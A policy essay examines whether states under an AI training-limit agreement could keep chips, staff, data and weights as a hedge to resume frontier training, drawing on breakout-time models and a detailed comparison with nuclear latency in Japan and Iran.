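# Latent Frontier-Training Capacity as a National Security Hedge Under an AI Agreement

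## Giving up training runs while keeping the means to resume them

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could require states to stop training the most powerful models but let them keep the specialized chips, engineers, data and existing models they would need to start again. A state would then resume training if a rival cheated or the agreement collapsed. Japan is a familiar parallel in nuclear policy, since it has forgone nuclear weapons but has the materials and skills to make them. Some writers on AI think defense ministries would accept limits only on these terms. Others think a standing ability to restart would ruin any agreement that allowed it.

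No agreement limiting frontier training is in force as of December 2026. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full text of a proposed agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Nobody has observed a state under such limits, so arguments about them have to rely on nuclear history, draft treaties, formal models and chip counts.

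### What an agreement could limit

To make a model, a developer runs a program on thousands of chips at once to adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers (or more) that determine how it behaves. One such job, from start to finish, is a training run. A *frontier training run* is one large enough to produce a model at least as capable as the best existing ones, so the bar rises as models improve. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier AI by comparison with today's most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

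*Compute* is the computing power used for AI, supplied by specialized chips in data centers. Analysts measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to halt runs above a set size, treats that total as a key factor in what a model can do. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used in frontier language-model runs had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Hardware is measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the amount of compute, from any type of chip, that matches one Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. At peak speed, which no real run sustains, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of Grok 4's size in about two months.

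The size of a training run is the easiest thing to limit in a treaty. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Their draft also bars parties from holding more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The two rules support each other, since 16 H100s running at peak speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

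Neither rule stops progress altogether. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a ceiling on training compute would not pause AI development, even if set below commonly used levels, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models allowed under it. Scher and colleagues therefore add a third kind of limit, on research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification.

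An agreement could instead limit capability directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). These proposals concern companies more than states. A treaty between rival states would be harder to verify because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Inspectors can more easily count chips, which are expensive, specialized and needed by the thousands for frontier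 training.

How much of its capacity to resume training a state keeps depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on the size of training runs alone leaves that capacity intact. A limit on chips reduces the available hardware, and a ban on research lets skills and methods become outdated.

### What a state would keep

*Latent training capacity* consists of the chips, power, staff, data, methods and stored models that would let a state resume frontier training, whether or not it intends to. These components differ considerably in how scarce they are and how easy they would be to take away.

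Chips and electric power determine how large a training run can be and how fast it goes. They are also the hardest inputs for a state to replace, since TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete more than 20 runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, to run the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

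Staff supply the judgment about which experiments to run and what to do when a large run goes wrong, but they can leave. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as originating from or working in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that those countries could call some of them home. A state that relies on foreign researchers could lose this part of its capacity if they went home.

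Data is the least scarce input to frontier training. Most of the data behind frontier models is already public, according to the *Blueprint*, and the costly part is cleaning it and paying experts to label it. A state that has done this work can store the cleaned and labeled data.

Methods are the algorithms and engineering recipes that turn chips and data into a good model. Finding them takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A state that kept the results would not have to repeat those experiments. Methods can also accumulate during a pause. Under Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones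 are too dangerous to use. The research group Forethought objects in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a defector could start using all the banned algorithms almost at once.

Stored weights let a state start from a finished model instead of from scratch. It can train the old model further, train a new one on its outputs (a technique called distillation), or use it to help with research. Existing models already speed up work on their successors, so a stored model can replace some of the missing staff. *AI breakout time*, a forum essay of September 2026, argues that destroying the weights of the strongest models would push everyone's starting point back, though no further than the best model whose weights anyone can download. The destruction would be hard to verify because copies are easy to store. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size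 of a phone.

Inspectors could therefore reliably control only part of this capacity. A treaty body can count, locate and withhold chips because they are physical, but data and algorithms are easy to copy. Scher and colleagues would police research through interviews and whistleblowers, which is probably the best anyone could do but is much weaker than counting chips.

### Capacity the economy keeps anyway

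Much latent capacity would survive an agreement without any government deciding to preserve it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, that perhaps 16 million were running, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran cloud customers' workloads, the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds, and models for biology, robotics and other fields. Frontier labs also use much of their own hardware for purposes other than training. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly as much compute to answer its users as it did for research and development.

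Frontier training draws on the same pool of chips as other uses. If it stopped, most of the chips would stay in use, and a government that wanted to resume training could redirect many of them. A country with a large AI industry therefore has a latent capacity for frontier training, whether or not its defense ministry has considered it.

*Hedging* means deliberately keeping a latent capacity so that a state can take back an option it gave up. Capacity beyond ordinary commercial need, such as a powered data center with no customers or a salaried training team with no product, is only a rough sign of hedging, because a company can have honest reasons to build ahead of demand. A *reserve* is the capacity that an agreement expressly lets a state keep. Plan A's reserve consists of chips that each country holds in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to its stocks before the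 deal.

### Latency, breakout and the time to respond

Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear policy. A state has *nuclear latency* if it has the technology, material and expertise to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. The term implies nothing about intentions, and analysts usually apply it to Canada and the Netherlands. A state is *hedging* if, for example, it enriches far more uranium than its reactors can use so that a later government can decide to build weapons.

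*Breakout* means leaving or violating an agreement and moving at once to the prohibited capability. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state can also break out in secret. In AI, this would be a *covert project*, an undeclared program run by or for a state in breach of its agreement.

*Breakout time* is how long a state would need to reach a prohibited capability after deciding to break out. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. *AI breakout time* would apply the same idea to AI by setting the permitted level of capability low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach a dangerous level. The margin is wide because a better model helps its makers build a still better one, whereas producing one batch of enriched uranium does not speed up the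 next. The essay also calls for at least a year of real warning even if the estimate turns out to be badly wrong.

Breakout time describes the violator, while the *response window* is the time a complying state has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its strategic position. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works through a case in which two countries have paused and the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. That country needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because at first it advances mostly by absorbing what the leader already knows, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to notice and restart, so if restarting takes three months, it must notice within nine. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the figures are not a forecast for any real pair of countries.

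### The same capacity answers cheating and makes it possible

The leader's latent capacity leaves more time for detection by shortening its restart, but the follower's leaves less by shortening the 12 months it needs to catch up. In Gan's calculation, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. If the leader needed three months to restart, it would have about six weeks to detect what the follower was doing.

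The central difficulty with a permitted reserve is that the capacity that lets a state answer a rival's cheating also lets it cheat. Gan's model shows why the capacity is hard to do without. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other never responds. If the other finds out in time and restarts, the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0, the value of an open race. The other country prefers that race to not responding, which would give it 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible. If it could not restart, the cheater would get 3.2 even when caught.

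Forethought sees the same stockpile as a danger. The more chips and unused algorithms accumulate during a pause, the faster a defector could move, and a government that fears its rival may go first has a reason to go first itself. Removing the capacity on both sides would solve this problem if the removal were complete and each side could verify it. Otherwise, the safety of keeping a reserve depends largely on whether any arrangement can make it more useful for responding to a breakout than for starting one.

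Writers have taken four positions on the capacity to resume training. The first is that states should keep it, because it deters cheating and because governments, as Finke expects, will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. Scher and colleagues would limit or remove it by monitoring chips and stopping the research that makes them more productive. The AI Futures Project would let computing power grow but have the United States and China each place its data centers where the other could destroy them in response to a violation. The fourth position is that defense establishments would refuse an agreement even if they could keep a reserve. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, gives one reason, which is that leaders in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite vulnerability to their greatest rival to escape a danger that still looked diffuse and uncertain.

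## Nuclear latency in Japan and Iran

By the standard international measure, Japan has enough separated plutonium on its own soil for about 1,200 nuclear bombs, and no government has attacked its plants or imposed sanctions over them. In June 2025, Iran had enough enriched uranium for about ten bombs if enriched further, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Defenders of a latent training capacity can cite Japan and critics can cite Iran, so it matters why the two countries were treated differently.

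### From reactor fuel to weapons material

A nuclear explosive needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope U-235. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, and almost all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5% U-235, while weapons designers want about 90%. The same gas centrifuges can produce both. They spin a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier U-238 drifts toward the wall, and each machine passes slightly richer gas to the next.

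Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of U-235. Reaching 3.5% means removing 800 of the others, and going from there to 90% means removing only about 192 more. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). By the standard formula, producing a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 SWU from natural uranium, 54 from 3.5% uranium, and a little over 2 from 60% uranium. A country that has enriched uranium to 3.5% for ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about 70% of the work toward weapons uranium, and a country that has reached 60% has done almost 99% of it.

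Plutonium forms inside uranium-fueled reactors as U-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant extracts it by chopping up the spent fuel, dissolving it in acid and separating out the plutonium chemically. Operators can then blend it with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for reactors. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in weapons because some of its isotopes can start the chain reaction too early, but the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state could still build a bomb with it.

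The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that it stays in civilian use. One of its two measures is the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that these figures allow for manufacturing losses and differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

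The second yardstick is timeliness. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals date from 1977, when an advisory group offered its numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The one-month goal is loose, because the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. A monthly inspection might therefore detect the diversion only after the parts were made.

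### How Japan came to have a full fuel cycle

Japan has almost no uranium, oil or gas. In its first long-term nuclear plan, published in 1956, it expected to eventually use breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume, and so to need a domestic plant to extract the plutonium. The Atomic Energy Basic Act, passed in 1955, limited all nuclear work to peaceful purposes.

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, gave Japan's nuclear program military significance. Eisaku Satō, who became prime minister the next month, privately favored a Japanese bomb, but in 1967 he publicly announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them in. A few months later he tied the principles to continued protection by the US nuclear arsenal. His government also commissioned a secret study, written between 1968 and 1970 and leaked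 in 1994, which weighed the technical, economic and diplomatic case for a bomb. The study concluded that Japan should not build one because the US deterrent was enough, Japan's crowded cities were too vulnerable to a nuclear exchange, and other countries would probably isolate Japan.

Under a 1969 foreign ministry planning paper, Japan would do without nuclear weapons for the time being but would keep the economic and technical potential to make them and resist outside interference with that potential. No other known Japanese document comes closer to describing a deliberate hedge. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

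The United States supplied much of Japan's reactor fuel, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, turned American opinion against reprocessing. The Carter administration tried to keep Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, from opening, then agreed in 1977 to let it run for two years on limited amounts of fuel. Extensions followed, and in 1988 the two countries replaced case-by-case approval with advance consent for 30 years. That agreement stayed in force when the term ended in 2018, but either side can now end it on six months' notice, which gives the United States fairly direct leverage over Japan's plutonium program.

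Tokai is now closed, and its much larger successor, at Rokkasho in northern Japan, was due to be completed in 1997 but has yet to open. At its design capacity, the plant would reprocess 800 tons of spent fuel and separate 6.6 tons of plutonium a year (Takubo and von Hippel, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, 2023), or about 825 significant quantities. The owner has postponed completion 27 times, most recently because regulators questioned its analysis of how the ground would behave in an earthquake. The current deadline is the end of March 2027. *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the prefecture's governor expects another delay but the central government insists on the date. Under the operating plan described in *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile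 Materials, 2026), the plant would separate its first 0.6 tons of plutonium in late fiscal 2027 and reach 3.2 tons a year in fiscal 2030.

Japan owns plutonium that it separated in the past or paid others to separate. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists 44.4 tons at the end of 2025, of which 9.9 tons were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. The domestic stock grew by 1.3 tons that year because France shipped back finished MOX fuel and no Japanese reactor loaded any plutonium. Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that declares tons of civilian plutonium under the IAEA's guidelines.

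Japan's official policy is to shrink its plutonium stockpile, but the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) forecasts that it will dip to about 43.6 tons and then rise to as much as 45 tons by March 2029. Plutonium from the Rokkasho plant would take about four years to be made into fuel and reach a power station, so running the plant would increase the stockpile before any of that plutonium was used.

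All of this material in Japan is under IAEA safeguards. In June 2026 the agency again reported no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. The finding on undeclared activity depends on the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access than the NPT's standard safeguards. Civilian plutonium elsewhere often lacks even standard safeguards. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) counted 379 tons worldwide, of which only about 146 tons were under international safeguards.

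Even when a country cooperates fully, safeguards on a large reprocessing plant are imprecise, because the plutonium inspectors measure never exactly matches the amount on the books. In 2025 the difference at Japan's reprocessing facilities was 3.2 kg, although they separated no plutonium that year. If measurements at a fully operating Rokkasho were off by 1%, the discrepancy would be 66 kg a year, or eight significant quantities. The IAEA has tried to compensate by building instruments into Rokkasho and running a laboratory on site.

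### Hedge or energy policy

Japan's official reason for the fuel cycle is energy. Reprocessing makes fuller use of imported uranium and reduces the volume and toxicity of high-level waste, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*. A more practical reason is that utilities have nowhere to put their spent fuel. Cooling pools at three power stations will be full within five years, as Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. Aomori Prefecture accepted spent fuel at Rokkasho on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and could demand that the utilities take it back if the plan were abandoned. *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), also by IPFM, puts the storage problem first among the reasons Japan persists with reprocessing.

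Much about Japan's plutonium program also seems unsuited to a weapons reserve. A government that urgently wanted one would hardly accept 27 delays or leave more than three-quarters of its plutonium in Europe. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan is fissile, while weapons designers prefer material that is at least 93% plutonium-239.

The argument that Japan's plutonium program is a hedge starts with its poor economics. MOX costs more than ordinary fuel, and in 2016 Japan gave up on Monju, the prototype breeder reactor meant to justify the program. Politicians have sometimes spoken openly of the military by-product. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister and later prime minister, said in 2011 that Japan's civilian reactors were a tacit nuclear deterrent because they would let it build a warhead quickly. In 2012 parliament added national security to the stated aims of the Atomic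 Energy Basic Act.

Both readings are probably partly right. Utilities, local governments and the industry ministry have kept the fuel cycle going for their own reasons, and some security officials have welcomed this. A rival would assess Japan's capacity in much the same way under either reading, and would perhaps find it less alarming than the plutonium figures suggest. According to an internal government study that the *Sankei Shimbun* newspaper reported in 2006, Japan would need three to five years to build a prototype warhead. It has the material but lacks a tested design, a test site and a force to deliver the weapon.

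The United States tolerates this capacity because Japan is an ally under its protection, because it holds consent rights over Japan's nuclear fuel, and because it would rather Japan have plutonium than nuclear weapons. China has objected more often. In 2014, Beijing complained about weapons-grade plutonium that Japan had received for research decades earlier. Tokyo and Washington then announced the return of several hundred kilograms to the United States, and completed the shipment in 2016. China has never treated Japan's remaining plutonium as grounds for using force, and an attack on Japan would mean war with the United States.

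The arrangement has come under some strain. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to tell parliament whether a revised security strategy would keep the three non-nuclear principles. On December 18, during a diplomatic crisis with China, an unnamed member of her staff said Japan should consider having its own nuclear weapons. The government said its policy had not changed. China's foreign ministry called the remark a serious matter, and in January 2026 two Chinese think tanks argued that it reflected more than one person's opinion.

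South Korean advocates of nuclear latency want to catch up with Japan. Around seven in ten South Koreans tell pollsters they want their own nuclear weapons, and a growing group of politicians and scholars proposes latency as a compromise. The country has a large reactor fleet but lacks US consent to enrich or reprocess on the terms Japan has. In November 2025 Washington said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Advocates present parity with Japan as fair treatment between allies. Japan's tolerated hedge has thus become a reason for South Korea to ask for the same.

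### The deal that put a number on breakout

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, left Iran with a working enrichment program. American negotiators started with a target breakout time of at least a year and bargained over the quantities that would produce it, a method that proposals to limit AI have since borrowed. Breakout time meant the time needed to make 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 25 kg of U-235. Turning that uranium into a warhead would take additional time, but inspectors can monitor enrichment plants much more easily than they can find a weapons workshop.

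Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, depends on how many centrifuges it is running, how much enriched uranium it has stored, and how highly that uranium is enriched. In 2013 Iran was running about 10,000 IR-1s, its basic centrifuge, with thousands more installed but idle, and had roughly 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s, capped its stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains 203 kg of uranium, and banned enrichment above 3.67%.

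The arithmetic below assumes that an IR-1 delivers 0.9 SWU a year and leaves out the time to reconnect the machines for higher enrichment.

| Situation | Work still needed (SWU) | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 1,500 | 9,000 | 2 months |
| Centrifuge limit only | 1,500 | 4,550 | 4 months |
| Stockpile limit only | 4,400 | 9,000 | 6 months |
| All JCPOA limits | 4,400 | 4,550 | 12 months |
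| Same centrifuges and stockpile size, but enriched to 20% | 290 | 4,550 | 3 weeks |

With its old stockpile, Iran could start from 3.5% uranium and needed only 54 SWU for each of the 27.8 kg needed for a bomb, or about 1,500 SWU in all. Halving the number of centrifuges doubled the time. Cutting the stockpile mattered more, because 203 kg of low-enriched uranium contains less than a third of the U-235 needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Together, the two limits increased the time to almost exactly a year. They depended on the cap on enrichment, because if Iran had been allowed to keep the same 203 kg at 20%, even the reduced number of centrifuges could have produced enough uranium for a bomb in about three weeks.

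These results agree with the Obama administration's public estimates of two to three months before the deal and a year under it. Critics thought the year was optimistic. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, argued that Iran could cut this to about seven months by reinstalling more advanced centrifuges that the deal only required it to store. Inspectors monitored the stored machines, so they would have seen the attempt from the start.

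Iran might also have tried to enrich uranium at a secret site, where the size of its declared program would hardly matter. The deal therefore let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium supply from the mine onward for 25 years and its manufacture of centrifuge parts for 20. A secret plant would then have needed secret sources of both uranium and centrifuge parts. The deal blocked the plutonium route by requiring Iran to remove the core of its reactor at Arak and forgo reprocessing for 15 years.

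The strongest objection to the deal was that its main limits would expire. The limit on the number of centrifuges would last 10 years, and the limits on the stockpile and enrichment level would last 15 years. President Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. Supporters thought that a decade or more of delay was worth having and that Iran might change in the meantime. Opponents thought the deal would legitimize a large enrichment program once the limits ended.

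The deal did not last long enough to test either view. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded the stockpile cap and the 3.67% enrichment limit in July 2019. It was enriching to 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April, using centrifuges several times as productive as the IR-1. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days.

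### Strikes on latent programs

Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to IAEA figures cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It contained about 264 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Even the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges permitted under the JCPOA could have enriched enough of it for one bomb to weapons grade in about five days.

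On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined on June 22 with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. American officials said the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by around two years, while a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months.

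The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about the program. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report described in Reuters's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but no other facility, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, and in September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

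Diplomacy has not restored much. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, during negotiations, and hit more nuclear facilities. A memorandum of understanding in June required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Diluting it to the old 3.67% level would undo only about a quarter of the enrichment work. Dilution also adds uranium, so Iran would have something like 8,000 kg, about 40 times the JCPOA's cap. The ceasefire collapsed in July.

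By November, Iran's security chief was again ruling out any transfer of the uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*), and the government had told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of attack. It said it was still firmly committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allowed (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that it restore access (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

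The evidence from earlier strikes on whether force works is mixed. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007. Iraq started again afterward, while Syria is not known to have done so. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret and better-funded program. A strike can destroy buildings that inspectors know about, but it also gives the target a reason to hide the next ones.

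### Whether latency brings safety, leverage or attack

*Never Say Never Again* (2002), by the former Israeli nuclear official Ariel Levite, is the usual starting point for the study of nuclear hedging. Levite surveyed states that had started toward nuclear weapons and stopped, and found that many kept an option to resume. He defined hedging as maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable way to acquire the weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years. In his account, hedging often made it easier for a government to stop, because it could reassure its own generals and scientists that the decision was reversible. This is the closest nuclear evidence for the idea that defense establishments accept restraint when they can reverse it. However, these historical cases cannot show how many of the governments would have stopped without an option to resume.

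To measure latency for statistical work, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) recorded in *Almost Nuclear* the enrichment and reprocessing plants, including laboratory-scale ones, that countries built between 1939 and 2012. They found such plants in about 30 countries and compared these countries' involvement in militarized disputes with that of other countries. Their first results suggested that latency made a country less likely to be targeted.

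Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark (2017) looked for the same advantage in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* and found little of it. In their analysis, latent states lacked the protection that nuclear-armed states have, and their programs could bring pressure from abroad. The two teams disagree partly because countries do not acquire latency at random. Governments that expect trouble have more reason to build the plants, which can make latency look dangerous. Others, like West Germany, built them under a US guarantee that would have kept them safe anyway. Because there are so few latent countries and they differ in so many ways, the result depends heavily on which comparisons a researcher makes.

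*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) and a 2023 book that extends it to cases including Japan and Iran argue that a state can win concessions by threatening to build a bomb, provided that it can also credibly promise to stop if it gets what it wants. Leverage is greatest at an intermediate stage, because a state with little nuclear technology can't make a credible threat, while the other side doubts that a state close to a bomb will stop. The argument fits Iran quite well. Iran won recognition of its enrichment program when it was a few months from a bomb's worth of uranium, and was bombed after that time had shrunk to days.

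In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang distinguishes four ways states have pursued nuclear weapons. Japan is a hedger, keeping the option to build them in case it loses American protection. Other states pursue them openly and quickly, under the protection of a great power that tolerates the program, or in secret. States that hide their programs run the greatest risk of a preventive attack because discovery convinces rivals that their intentions are hostile. Iran hid its weapons work until about 2003 and behaved more like a hedger afterward, so its rivals had reason to suspect that it had only paused that work.

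Fuhrmann returned to the question in *Influence without Arms* (2024), with new statistics and case studies. He concluded that latency can deter attacks and win influence over allies, but can also set off arms races and preventive attacks, especially when others think the state is heading for a weapon. Latency can deter because an attacked state might build a bomb in response, might use one later in the same conflict, or might secretly have one already. He argues that latency works best when a state can show restraint.

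The attacks on Iran came after the period covered by the 2015 dataset. They are evidence against any simple claim that being close to a bomb keeps a country safe, since Iran was closer than ever when Israel struck. One could reply that Iran would have been safe with an actual bomb, as some Iranian politicians have concluded. That conclusion would worry anyone designing an agreement around latency.

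### What separates the two cases

Measured in significant quantities, Japan's domestic plutonium stock is more than 100 times as large as Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium was in June 2025. Technical closeness to a bomb therefore cannot explain why other countries treated them differently. Japan's alliance with the United States explains much of the difference. Japan needs a bomb less while American forces protect it, and the United States can threaten to withdraw both that protection and Japan's nuclear fuel. Iran had no such protector, and Israel, which feared it most, had aircraft that could reach it. An alliance does not guarantee tolerance, however. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea into canceling its purchase of a French reprocessing plant because it suspected a weapons program. An AI agreement between the United States and China would differ seriously from Japan's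 case, since neither country has a stronger ally that could reassure it or hold it back.

Openness also helps. Japan publishes its plutonium holdings to the kilogram and accepts inspection everywhere. Iran concealed its Natanz plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and its Fordow plant until 2009. But from 2016 to 2018 Iran was under the most intrusive inspection the IAEA had ever carried out, and the United States still left the deal, citing its end dates, Iran's missiles and Iran's conduct in the region. Inspectors could confirm what Iran had at the time, but not what it would do once the limits expired.

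That judgment about the future seems to matter most. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined when states attacked or considered attacking other countries' nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. An attack was more likely if the two countries had fought before, the target's government was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. Iran met all three conditions for Israel. It had also run a weapons project and was enriching uranium to 60% without a convincing civilian use. Japan meets only the first condition for the United States, because the two countries fought until 1945 but have been allies for more than 70 years. China and Japan have a history of war and increasingly opposed interests. China's reaction to one unnamed official in December 2025 suggests that its tolerance of Japan's plutonium depends a good deal on Japan's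 continued restraint and its alliance with the United States.

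## The case for keeping a capacity to resume

The cases of Japan and Iran provide evidence of how other countries react to a latent capacity, but little evidence of what a country's own generals want before they accept a limit. The best record of that is the American debate over nuclear testing, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, put their terms in writing.

The reasoning behind such terms also applies to AI. A government that stops frontier training could come to regret it if a rival cheats, a country outside the agreement catches up, or the danger that justified stopping turns out to be smaller than it looked. In each case, a government that can resume quickly would lose some months, while one that has scrapped its chips and let its engineers go could lose its position permanently. A capacity to resume should also deter cheating, as it can in Gan's model.

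Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea through nuclear policy and quotes the strategist Herman Kahn. Kahn thought a state able to expand its forces quickly could more safely accept an agreement with known weaknesses, and that the prospect of a faster arms race was a believable penalty for Soviet cheating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defense ministry values a working agreement at 10 units and expects to lose 90 if the agreement fails and the ministry cannot restart training. It breaks even at a 10% chance of failure, since 0.9 × 10 equals 0.1 × 90. If a reserve of training capacity cuts the loss to 30, the ministry breaks even at 25%, so it could accept an agreement that is more likely to fail. But its rival will want a reserve too. If the two reserves together raise the chance of failure from 8% to 30%, the ministry would be better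 off if neither side had one.

### The testing moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty bound them, and a speaker in the later Senate debate called the moratorium only a de facto suspension (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again, but promised to announce any resumption first. France took no part in the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union warned that it might have to resume testing if France continued.

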